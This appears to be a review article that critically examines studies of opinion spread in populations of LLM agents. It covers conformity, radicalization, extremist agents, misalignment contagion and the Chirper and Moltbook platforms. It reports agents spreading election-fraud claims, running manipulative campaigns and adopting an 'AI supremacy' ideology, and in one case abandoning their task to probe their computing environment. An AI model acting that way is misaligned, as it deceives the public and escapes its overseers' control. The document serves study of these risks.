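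According to the paper, fewer than 10% can also suffice in some cases, but its formula implies that such cases are unusual. With $\beta=2$ and a lean of 0.1, turning a large population against its lean takes about 15 stubborn agents for every 50 ordinary ones, while turning it back takes about six. With no lean, it takes about ten. Turning a population against its lean with fewer than 10% requires weak conformity, with $\beta$ no higher than about 1.5, and a lean close to zero. A small group has a much better chance when it pushes in the direction the model already leans, as in the naming game.

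De Marzo and colleagues argue that a minority could also tip a population by looking larger than it is, because agents respond to the opinions they see. It could post more often or get a platform's algorithm to promote its posts. This is plausible, but their simulations did not test it, since every agent appears on the list exactly once.

### What the lists leave out

An agent in these simulations sees no arguments, only 49 short lines, most of which may contain the same phrase. It may therefore be responding partly to repetition itself, since Hu and Qu found that models give up correct answers after reading an unattributed repetition. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompt wordings that De Marzo and colleagues tried, although $\beta$ and $h$ changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary. But every wording attributed the opinions to other agents or participants. Presenting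 the same phrases without attribution would show how much of $\beta$ is a response to peers.

Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dolan describes a related experiment in which models judged simple images, such as which of two lines matched a reference line. They answered perfectly alone but often gave the wrong answer when told that others had chosen it. They were more likely to do so when the others were called "scientists" or "judges" than when they were called "kids" or "chatbots".

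De Marzo and colleagues describe their agents as individually aligned with human values, but they measure $h$, a lean between two phrases. A population that leans towards pizza and settles on pasta therefore counts as "misaligned". On most of the political pairs, people disagree about which side is right, so a departure from the model's lean is not in itself harmful. The experiment gives good evidence that a displayed majority can override a lean. It would be more informative about safety if the opinions included ones that developers train models to reject, such as support for deceiving a user.

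The paper predicts that the problem will grow as models improve, because more capable models follow majorities more closely, but the evidence for this is thin. Within three model families, the larger model tended to conform more, but the difference was pronounced only in Qwen 2.5. In Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the larger model also had slightly stronger leans, which make a population harder to trap. The commercial models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off and GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting, so their results don't show how a frontier model would respond if it had time to consider why 45 other agents agree.

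### Why group size matters

Simulating large populations by calling a language model for every move is impractical. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this for the naming game. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each history, then used those probabilities to simulate populations. The results closely matched direct runs with the models. This supports the earlier point that single-agent tests can reveal a collective bias, provided they cover the histories that agents will have.

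The study used eleven word pairs with known social associations and four models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. Interaction sometimes strengthened an individual preference, sometimes created one where agents started neutral, and sometimes reversed one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay" on its first move, but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Models with almost the same first-move preferences could also settle on different words, with Qwen and Phi populations choosing "her" and GPT and Llama populations choosing "his".

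Larger populations were more predictable. Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but the share of agreeing populations that chose "African" rose steadily with size:

| Agents | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three agents, whichever word happens to do well in the first few rounds fills everyone's memory and becomes the one they agree on. In a group of 1,000, early luck averages out, and a slight tendency in how agents respond to their histories decides the result. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with ten agents can therefore make either outcome look possible when a full deployment would always produce the same one.

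Flint and colleagues also use the term "collective misalignment", but they mean that the group's choice differs from what single agents initially prefer. They explicitly distinguish this from misalignment with human values. Agents that settle on "her" have learned which word earns points, and the game does not test their attitude to women.

When every agent sees the whole population, size can have the opposite effect. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) used the same kind of list as the later study, but with meaningless opinions named "k" and "z". They swapped the names at random to cancel any bias toward one name, which leaves only $\beta$. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents did so in none.

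For most of these models, conformity weakened as the list grew longer, while the level needed for full agreement rose. The reason for the rise is simple. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent gives the other answer with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents then has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, and complete agreement is likely only if that number is below about one:

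$$\beta>\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Llama 3 70B fell below it at about 30 agents, GPT-4o at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above it at 1,000, the largest size tested.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia also show a population of 150 Llama agents breaking up into smaller, stable groups, but these groups are poor evidence of factions because the agents did not choose to separate. Whenever a group failed to agree after an average of ten updates per agent, the program divided it by current opinion and started again with the parts. A group can also fail to agree completely without forming two camps. With $\beta=1.5$, for instance, about 11 of 150 agents would be dissenting at any moment, and the dissenters would keep changing, since no agent has a memory or a view of its own to defend.

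The size limit may apply only to older models. In the 2026 study, conformity stayed the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, while the leans tended to shrink. On those results, larger populations would be at least as easy to trap on the wrong side. The two studies used different models and different kinds of opinion, so it is unclear which difference matters. Trouble reading long lists does not obviously explain the limit, because the earlier models did about as well on simple counting tasks when the lists were longer.

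### Debates on a network

Agents in a real system would usually see only some of the other agents, and would hear reasons for their opinions. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placed 100 agents on networks and had them debate whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Opinions ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and all agents started at one end or the other. In each round, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour and either accepted it and moved one step towards the neighbour's opinion, rejected it and moved one step away, or ignored it.

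The researchers built the networks with a homophily setting. At 0, agents link only to the opposite side; at 0.5, they ignore sides; and at 1, they link only to their own. The two models, both small, behaved very differently. With 50 agents on each side, Llama 3.2 3B populations drifted towards agreeing with the statement at every setting up to 0.75, more slowly as homophily rose. At 1, several opinions remained after 100 rounds. Gemma 3 4B populations stayed divided 50–50 at every setting.

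Gemma's stability may partly reflect the limits of the opinion scale. An agent at 0 that rejects an argument for 6 cannot move any further away, so constant rejection looks the same as constant indifference. Llama's drift at full homophily is also odd, because under the study's rules two agents with equal opinions never change. The drift must have begun across a few links between the camps, perhaps left over from the small network that the program starts with.

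Gemma agents became much more responsive when the prompt also included the distribution of opinions among their neighbours. Evenly divided populations with low homophily now moved towards agreeing with the statement, while those with full homophily stayed split. Arguments alone had barely moved the agents, so the information about their neighbours' opinions seems to have made the difference. This fits the strong response to lists in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments.

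Cau and colleagues also started some populations with only 10 agents in favour of the statement and 90 against. When Gemma agents could see the distribution of opinions around them, the 10 won over many others only at a homophily setting of 0. The 90 were then linked almost entirely to members of the minority, so each of them saw a local majority for the minority's view. At settings of 0.25 and above, about 90% of the population stayed opposed. Llama agents shown the same information moved towards the minority's view at every setting short of full homophily, even where most of their neighbours disagreed with it. Conformity can't explain this shift, but a readiness to accept positive statements might, and the researchers gave the minority the positive view to test for it.

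These comparisons use one topic, two models and one network for each level of homophily. The researchers also devised the rule that rejection pushes opinions further apart, and they did not test a version without it.

### When a population splits instead of agreeing

If every agent sees every other, the response curve rules out two lasting camps. With $\beta$ above 1, an even split is unstable, and a small imbalance grows until one side has most of the population. With $\beta$ below 1 and no lean, an even split can last, but only because agents answer largely at random and keep changing sides.

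Two camps can last if agents mostly see opinions from their own side. Suppose that a population with no built-in preference for either opinion splits into two equal camps, and that the same curve applies to the opinions each agent sees. For $\beta=2$, the camps survive only if at least 81% of those opinions come from the agent's own camp. For $\beta=4$, 69% is enough, so stronger conformity lets camps survive more contact with each other. De Marzo and colleagues did not run their experiment on networks, but this prediction would be fairly easy to test. The prediction agrees with the simulations by Piao and colleagues, where two camps lasted when agents could drop their contacts but one camp took over on random or fixed networks.

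A population can also fail to agree because agreement is unstable, meaning that a few departures from it spread instead of dying out. In the naming game, this instability kept large Llama populations from settling on either "less" or "more", although agents earned points for matching. The populations kept using both words without dividing into groups.

Every population in these experiments ran on a single backbone model, so none could split along model lines. Flint and colleagues suggest testing mixed populations next. Those experiments could start with "her" and "his", since Qwen and GPT populations reach opposite conventions on their own. If agents mostly interacted with others on the same model, each group might keep its own word, and the experimenter could then increase contact between the groups until one word took over.

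## Experiments with extreme and harmful views

In the experiments described so far, agents mostly settled on letters, words or positions that people dispute in good faith. The experiments below involve views that are harmful or held to an extreme degree. In nearly all of them, the experimenters wrote the extreme view or aim into at least one agent's prompt, so the results mostly concern how far such views spread and which models resist them.

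### Radicalization in a conversation between two agents

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), one agent, the influencer, tried to make the beliefs of another agent, the target, more extreme over 30 turns. Both agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The target played one of 3,309 personas, each based on one respondent's answers to the 2024 General Social Survey, which covers traits such as age, work, religion and politics.

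The influencer first chatted with the target until it could name a belief that mattered to the target. The target then named a related belief, and chose the belief it cared about least from a list of ten, with entries such as "mountains are more inspiring than beaches". The influencer tried to strengthen the important belief in the resonance condition and promoted the unimportant one in the persuasion condition. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

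Every five turns, the program asked the target about the belief and kept the answers out of the conversation. The answers gave six measures:

| Measure | What the target reported |
|---|---|
| Importance | How much the belief matters to it, on a five-point scale |
| Affective polarization | Its warmth towards supporters minus its warmth towards opponents, each from 0 to 100 |
| Financial commitment | How much it would pay each month to support the belief |
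| Time commitment | How many hours a week it would spend on the belief |
| Violent protest | Whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, on a five-point scale |
| War | Whether it would go to war to defend the belief, on a five-point scale |

To compare the two conditions, the researchers calculated a difference-in-differences for each measure $i$:

$$\Delta_i=(R_i^U-R_i^C)-(P_i^U-P_i^C)$$

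Here $R$ and $P$ are the average answers under resonance and persuasion, $U$ marks an influencer free to choose its tactics, and $C$ marks the control. Suppose importance averages 4.8 under resonance, compared with 4.2 in its control, and 3.1 under persuasion, compared with 2.8 in its control. Resonance then adds 0.6 and persuasion adds 0.3, so $\Delta = 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$.

Persuasion raised all six measures above the control, although its effect on violent protest was small and appeared only after about ten turns. $\Delta$ was positive for every measure, so strengthening an existing belief worked better than promoting a new one. Seckin and colleagues report a gap from the start of the conversation, which they attribute to the target's stronger attachment to the important belief. But subtracting the controls removes any difference in starting level, so attachment alone can't explain a gap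 that exists before the influencer has tried to persuade the target.

The target's answers about the related belief rose along with those about the important one, while its answers about the unimportant belief stayed low. This suggests that the target was not just giving higher answers to every question. The joint rise is also relevant to shared ideology, which requires linked attitudes. But some of the related beliefs were close to paraphrases of the important ones. One target's important belief, for example, was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. A change that spread from a belief about work to one about immigration would be much better evidence of a belief system.

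### What the radicalization scores measure

The influencer's instructions overlap with the questionnaire. The influencer had instructions to rate supporters at 100 and opponents at 0, and to devote 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month to the belief. The control influencer rated both sides at 50 and gave no time or money. A target that merely copied its partner's numbers would therefore look radicalized on three of the six measures, and the control influencer may have lowered its target's answers.

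The instructions don't mention protest or war, so those two measures are less open to this objection. But a different wording of the war question gave different results, apparently because it led more targets to answer that they were AI systems. The answers about violence are also hard to interpret, since many of the important beliefs were harmless and all the unimportant ones were trivial. An agent that becomes more willing to go to war over a trivial belief, such as one about mountains and beaches, is probably following the tone of the conversation.

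The main comparison gave similar results on Qwen3-8B, so the effect is not specific to Llama, but the researchers report no results for a larger model. They also tested only pairs of agents, and the targets were playing a role and only described what they would do. The study therefore shows that one agent can increase another's stated commitment, but not that a group would adopt the belief or act on it.

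### Five extremists among 104 agents

In their experiments with EXAM, Chen and colleagues usually placed five extremists among 104 agents, on a network where each agent had about six neighbours. In the opinion scenarios, the extremists' prompt fixed their answer to every question at one end of a seven-point scale and told them to recruit others. The other agents had ordinary personas, read the content that reached them and kept a diary of their beliefs. Each run ended when ratings had almost stopped changing, or after five rounds.

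Three of the four scenarios concerned opinions about a congressional election, a financial crisis and an epidemic. In the fourth, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The election scenario compared four backbone models on six questions, including how willing an agent was to share an unverified claim of election fraud. The table shows drift, the average movement towards the extremists' answers on the seven-point scale.

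| Backbone | Drift, all agents | Drift, ordinary agents | Agents near either end of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 | 2.72 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 | 2.83 | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 | 2.80 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 42% |

With DeepSeek, average willingness to share the fraud claim rose from 1.8 to 5.6. No agent on any backbone model refused to answer, even though the extremists had instructions to spread such claims.

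Claude's lower figure reflects a reversal after the first round. Its agents had drifted by 2.53 points after one round, almost as far as the others, but the drift fell to 1.15 in the second round and 0.90 by the fifth. If the test had stopped after one round, Claude would have seemed nearly as susceptible as the other models. The runs with the other three models ended after two rounds because their ratings had settled. They showed no sign of a reversal in the second round, but were too short to reveal a later one.

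### How much drift would there be without extremists?

Chen and colleagues did not run the opinion scenarios without extremists, so it is unknown how much of the drift the extremists caused. They measured drift by comparing the final ratings with a single survey from before the agents interacted. It therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed the answers, such as the description of the crisis, the agents' diaries or the influence of ordinary agents on one another. In the election scenario, all four backbones shared one set of starting ratings, and the drift also includes any difference between those ratings and what a backbone would have answered anyway.

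This matters most in the financial crisis scenario, where the number of extremists made almost no difference. Ordinary agents drifted by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. A single extremist may be enough, because every agent that receives its message can pass it on. But in the conformity experiments described earlier, stubborn agents usually had to be a substantial minority to sway a population. Alternatively, most of the drift might have occurred without extremists, because the scenario involves mortgage defaults, hidden losses and tightening credit, which could make an agent want to withdraw its money without encouragement.

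The scenario itself is a less plausible cause of the drift in the other two cases. Agents in the epidemic became much less willing to accept vaccines and wear masks, whereas an outbreak alone would presumably make them more willing. An approaching election is also not an obvious reason to start sharing claims of fraud. The extremists probably caused much of the drift in both cases, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

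### Placement and repeated play

In the epidemic scenario, Chen and colleagues placed the extremists at random, in the best-connected positions or in a connected cluster. They also compared two rules for how the extremists' message spreads. Placement hardly mattered when agents that received the message could keep passing it on indefinitely, and average drift was between 3.11 and 3.16 points. When ordinary agents could stop spreading the message, average drift was 3.15 points with random placement, 3.37 with a cluster and 3.66 with the best-connected positions.

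Oddly, drift was at least as high when agents could stop spreading the message as when they could not, possibly because the two rules also set the strength of each agent's exposure differently. More than 96% of the drift appeared in the first round under every combination, so the agents were mostly reacting to their first exposure.

Only the prisoner's dilemma scenario has a proper baseline, in which the same population played five rounds without extremists. The extremists always defected, and with them present, cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff was more than 30% below the baseline.

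If there were the usual five extremists, their own defections account for about 5 points of the 12-percentage-point fall in GPT-5.5's cooperation. The other 99 agents' cooperation rate fell from about 95% to 87%, and roughly half of that drop could be retaliation against the extremists. In the five pairs that the researchers summarize, the ordinary agent cooperated with the extremist once and then defected in every later round. If that was typical, reduced cooperation between ordinary agents accounts for only about 4 points of the overall fall. Agents could see which opponent they were playing and how it had behaved, so refusing to cooperate with a persistent defector was sensible and is not a sign of radicalization.

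### Ideologies in a team of coding agents

The agents in EXAM play people answering a survey, while the six agents in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shared a software project. One agent's prompt gave it an ideology and an urge to spread it, but that agent could only send private messages. To find prompts that spread well, the researchers ran an automated search that repeatedly altered them and kept the most successful.

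An agent counted as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. This is a better measure than a questionnaire in one respect, because agents write the file to guide their later work. But it can miss conversions, since an agent might adopt an idea without recording it.

Two of the ideologies, whale welfare and AI welfare, were mostly benign. Of the other two, one called for a single country to dominate the world, and the other, AI supremacy, called for AI systems to dominate humans. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The Haiku agents did adopt the benign ideologies. In one case where AI supremacy spread, the agents abandoned their task and began probing the computing environment, so the ideology affected their actions as well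 as their writing.

Network structure mattered more here than in most of the EXAM comparisons. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, the ideology rarely spread beyond that agent. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' prompts made them almost completely immune to the ideology.

GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in this experiment, while GPT-5.5 agents in EXAM moved almost three points towards the extremists. The experiments used different models and ideologies, but they also gave the agents different roles. A model playing an ordinary voter may treat changing its mind as part of the character, whereas a coding agent has a task that the ideology would interrupt. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that idle agents with no task or identity were more susceptible. Experiments with role-playing agents may therefore overstate how easily a working agent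 adopts an extreme view.

### Agents with a shared manipulative aim

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated an information operation, a campaign to manipulate public opinion on social media. The main experiments used 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Some were operators whose prompts told them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The rest were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, and half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign.

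In the first condition, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also proposed strategies every five rounds, and a separate agent selected the five most popular. The table shows averages over ten runs:

| Measure | Goal only | Named teammates | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that were of other operators' posts | 83% | 96% | 95% |
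| Reciprocity of ties between operators | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that simply knowing one's teammates produces almost as much coordination as deciding on a strategy together. But the prompt that names the teammates also contains an order to coordinate with them, described as "not optional". This condition therefore tests the effect of the order at least as much as the effect of knowing the teammates. Giving operators the names without the order would separate the two effects.

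The first column is more surprising, because 83% of the operators' re-shares went to one another even when they had no list of teammates. They could recognise allies by the hashtag, which only operators knew at the start. This resembles the factions that formed around visible labels, except that the operators had a reason to favour the hashtag, because they were prompted to promote it.

The campaign's effect on ordinary users was modest. They re-shared more of the operators' posts in the more organised conditions, but the number of comments per post and the diversity of the operators' audience barely changed. Sympathetic users adopted the hashtag faster than opponents. The researchers did not ask users what they believed, so the re-shares are not evidence that anyone changed their mind. A single larger run, with 100 operators among 500 agents, again showed more coordination in the second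 and third conditions than in the first.

The experiment gives good evidence that a group of agents can act together towards a manipulative aim. It doesn't show that the agents share an ideology, because their prompts assigned the aim and nobody tested whether they would keep it without that instruction.

### Misalignment contagion

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) studied whether antisocial attitudes can spread from one model to another through conversation alone, an effect the paper calls "misalignment contagion". Three agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game, either chicken or stag hunt. In each round they chatted briefly, then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent. The researchers ran more than 3,500 games with four models.

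Before and after each game, one player answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. In some games, all three players had the same prompt describing them as competitive game players. In others, only the tested player had that prompt. One opponent was told to value cooperation, and the other was told to win by any means, including deception.

The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in agreement with four antisocial traits: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, the belief that the ends justify the means, and willingness to use social engineering (manipulating people to achieve a goal). The last two columns cover games with mixed prompts in which the researchers tried to prevent the change.

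| Model | Same prompts | Mixed prompts | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt repeated with trait statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

The difference between the first two columns is the best estimate of contagion, because both columns include the effects of playing a competitive game. The difference is about 9 points for DeepSeek and 25 for Llama but close to zero for the other two models, which suggests that susceptibility depends heavily on the model. Chang and colleagues say that language models become more antisocial after play, but Qwen's antisocial scores fell and gpt-oss's hardly changed.

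### Steering with implicit traits

Repeating the system prompt at every turn to remind an agent of its original instructions made the scores worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that the prompt leaves out implicit traits, such as agreeableness, that the model had before the game. Another, simpler explanation is that the prompt tells the agent it is a competitive game player, so each repetition encourages it to compete.

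The alternative, steering with implicit traits, begins by testing the model before the game. Any trait on which at least 85% of its answers match counts as a core trait. During the game, the program repeats the system prompt and adds statements that express those traits, for example that it is important to treat people with kindness. The method needs no access to the model's internal workings. It beat repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons and also gave lower antisocial scores than no intervention.

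The statements come from the questionnaire used to score the agents, so the agents see part of the test during the game. This could inflate their scores on cooperative traits. The fall in antisocial scores is more convincing, because none of the models had an antisocial core trait to draw statements from.

The method also seems to need constant use. When the program added the statements in only about a quarter of turns, antisocial scores rose by 23 points for DeepSeek and 38 for Llama, which was no better than with no intervention. These runs covered only the prisoner's dilemma, however. The researchers report how often the players won but not how often they cooperated, so it is unclear whether the steered agents behaved better or only answered the questionnaire differently.

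### Can a harmful ideology arise without anyone planting it?

None of these experiments shows a harmful ideology arising on its own. The closest case is the games in which every player had the same prompt. In those games, DeepSeek and Llama players became more antisocial although nobody had told them to be malicious. But they were prompted to compete, and the prisoner's dilemma and chicken reward players who exploit a cooperative opponent. One version of the prisoner's dilemma also had a rule that the player with the lowest score would be shut down.

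Chang and colleagues also tracked only one player in each of these games, so they can't say whether the three players came to share attitudes. They didn't test whether the change lasted beyond the game either. To look for a shared ideology, they could move all three players to an unrelated task, question them separately, and compare their answers with those of agents that had played alone against a fixed program.

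Papadopoulos and colleagues note that self-spreading ideas could emerge without a specially designed prompt, but all of theirs began with one. The prompts their search developed often acquired the same themes, including consciousness, persistence and science-fiction role-play, although nobody had asked for them and largely regardless of the ideology the prompts carried. These themes are not harmful in themselves, and ideas could spread without them. Their recurrence suggests, however, that selecting messages only for how well they spread can also shape their content. The same kind of selection could happen without anyone designing it on a social platform that gives popular posts more visibility.

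## What agents do on social platforms built for them

Chirper and Moltbook are social networks where LLM agents hold accounts, post, comment and follow one another. Researchers can use records from these platforms to see whether like-minded groups form outside the laboratory, but they can rarely tell whether the agents sought out others who already agreed with them or came to agree through contact.

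### A year on Chirper

Chirper resembles the social network X. Most new agents get a "backstory", a prompt that describes their personality, and every agent has a memory of its past posts and actions. At each step, the program prompts an agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying, looking up trending posts or following someone. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy analysed 7 million posts and interactions by 32,000 of these agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

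Hashemi and Macy measured homophily by comparing the average vectors of agents' posts. Agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community in the follow network as to random outsiders, and 1.91 times as similar to agents they followed as to those they did not. The second figure is a ratio of similarities rather than probabilities, although Hashemi and Macy describe it as a greater tendency to follow similar agents. They also take it as evidence that agents were already alike when they connected, but they do not report excluding posts written after the connection from each agent's average. If the averages include those posts, the figure mixes selection with any later effects.

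Hashemi and Macy looked for social influence by measuring how similar connected agents were after different lengths of time. Similarity rose about sixfold in a year. It rose similarly among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so shared backstories can't be the whole explanation. Agents' posts also became less like their own backstories. Hashemi and Macy call the rise consistent with social influence, but it is also consistent with several other explanations.

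### How similarity can grow without influence

A hidden trait like the one that made Ian and Joey friends can also make a pair grow more alike over time. Suppose half the agents on a platform run on a model that drifts towards writing about robots, and the other half on a model that drifts towards cooking. In their first month, each agent picks one of ten subjects at random. Because agents mostly follow others who joined when they did, and the platform changed models at some point, 80% of links are between agents on the same model. Two linked agents share a subject 10% of the time in the first month and 80% a year later, although no agent has influenced another. Among random pairs, the figure rises from 10% to about 50%.

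Shalizi and Thomas also found that a popular test for distinguishing influence from similarity can suggest influence where there is none. The test uses one-way friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's past should predict Ian's behaviour better than Ian's past predicts Joey's. The same kind of asymmetry appeared in their simulation, in which nobody influenced anybody.

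On Chirper, the hidden trait could be the backbone model or the early posts that an agent keeps in its memory. Trending posts could also have moved many agents in the same direction. Because agents can unfollow one another, pairs still connected after a year may have been more alike from the start. Hashemi and Macy found that the agents' posts became easier for a detector to identify as machine-written over time, which suggests that writing was changing across the whole platform. They do not report how much more similar unconnected agents became over the same period. If only connected agents had become six times as similar, the gap between followed and other agents would probably be larger than 1.91, unless most links were new.

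Hashemi and Macy also predicted agents' opinions from their backstories, then added information about their neighbours. On a scale where 100 is perfect, this raised the score for predicting attitudes to humans from 80 to 83, and for political leaning from 64 to 69. They conclude that modelling social interactions is critical for understanding such agents. But hidden traits that neighbours share could produce the same improvement even if neighbours didn't influence each other, and Hashemi and Macy acknowledge that their findings are descriptive rather than causal.

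A better test would add a comparison that Shalizi and Thomas mention, a third person who is just as similar but could not have had any influence. On Chirper, this could be an agent whose posts the program never showed the follower. If followers grew closer to the agents they read than to these unread ones, influence would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Toxicity, politics and hostility towards humans

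Hashemi and Macy labeled posts with Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, and found that 9,813 agents, or 31%, had shared at least one toxic post. The average agent wrote more than 200 posts, so even rare scoring errors could affect many agents. If the scorer wrongly flagged one harmless post in 600, an average agent would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm. Some of the toxicity was certainly real, but the share of agents with at least one flagged post is a poor measure of how many were hostile.

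There is little evidence that toxic agents sought one another out. On a scale where 0 means links are unrelated to toxicity and 1 means they only join agents of the same kind, the follow network scored 0.06. It scored 0.10 when "toxic" meant at least four toxic posts, about half the level in comparable human networks. Two other measures in the paper's appendix conflict with these positive scores. Under the stricter definition, links between toxic and non-toxic agents were 1.66 times as common as expected, and links within each group were 0.76 times as common as expected.

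The evidence for political sorting is also weaker than it looks. Among 1,988 agents with a clear leaning, 84% were liberal, and links between liberals and conservatives were about a third as common as expected. But the score for political sorting was 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. Both results can be right if "expected" refers to the sizes of the groups and liberals accounted for about 94% of the ends of links. About 89% of links would then join agents on the same side by chance, compared with about 91% observed.

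Humans were the seventh most popular subject. Posts about them expressed less joy and more anger than other posts, but also more optimism. A language model rated each post's stance as −1, 0 or 1, and most agents' averages fell near −1 or 1. Hashemi and Macy treat this as polarization, but some agents may appear extreme because they rarely mentioned humans, since an agent with only one post about humans must average −1, 0 or 1.

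The hashtag #KillAllHumans involved 91 agents, about 0.3% of the total, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights. The first agent to use #KillAllHumans had few connections, and the hashtag did not spread far. It referred to a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration", so some of the posts were probably role-play. The researchers also asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Agents that were first told to consider the harm were 43% less willing. These are only stated intentions, but an attitude is not very firm if one extra instruction can weaken it this much.

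### Moltbook and the question of who wrote the posts

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, works like Reddit. Agents post in communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. Most run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes them at intervals to read and write. Within days of the launch, agents were debating their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and posting about Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans.

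Many of these posts may have come from people. Owners write a file that sets an agent's personality, and they can also tell the agent what to post. A security flaw initially let outsiders post as any agent. Scripts could register agents in bulk. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) tried to separate human from autonomous activity by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person giving it orders should make the intervals irregular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Li also examined six viral phenomena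 and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The classification may be flawed because the 14 days of data include a 44-hour shutdown. An agent that posted every four hours except during the shutdown would score just over 1, so the method would class it as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the gap. Li cites the shutdown as support for the method, because 87.7% of the agents that posted within six hours of the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the restart required every owner to log in again, so the first agents to return may have had more attentive owners. Promotional language and the characteristics of owners' accounts had no significant association with timing. Li interprets this as evidence that they capture different kinds of human involvement, but it also means that they don't confirm the timing measure.

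Even if an agent posts on a regular schedule, its views may not be its own, because its owner may have written them into its personality. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that few agents kept closely to their public descriptions. Only 6% of posts and 11% of comments matched the agent's description better than 95% of random pairings did. But an agent's public description may differ from its private instructions, so this is only weak evidence against the owners' influence.

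Crustafarianism, a religion on Moltbook, could have spread among agents even if a person invented it. Counting religious posts is a poor way to tell whether it did. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses keywords to find posts about religion, tribal identity and hostility to humans, but keywords also pick up jokes and criticism. According to *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that Moltbook appeared to generate religious and identity narratives but the interactions behind them were shallow. To identify believers, a researcher could question agents separately before they join the religion's submolt, after they join, and after they leave.

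### Two analyses of the whole platform

For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents, from the platform's launch to 6 October 2026. They found several statistical patterns familiar from human forums. A few posts received a huge number of comments while most received very few, and a few submolts received most of the posts. New comments became rarer as a post aged, roughly as activity fades on Twitter.

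On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Downvotes, the author's popularity and the age of the post did not explain the difference. The researchers excluded the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the stored comments.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether taking part in Moltbook changed the agents. They used vectors to measure how similar posts were and applied three main tests:

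| Question | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents move towards the platform's average post? | The first and second halves of each agent's posts | Agents moved away as often as towards it |
| Do agents write more of what earns votes? | An agent's next posts with its best- and worst-rated recent ones | About the same as with shuffled votes |
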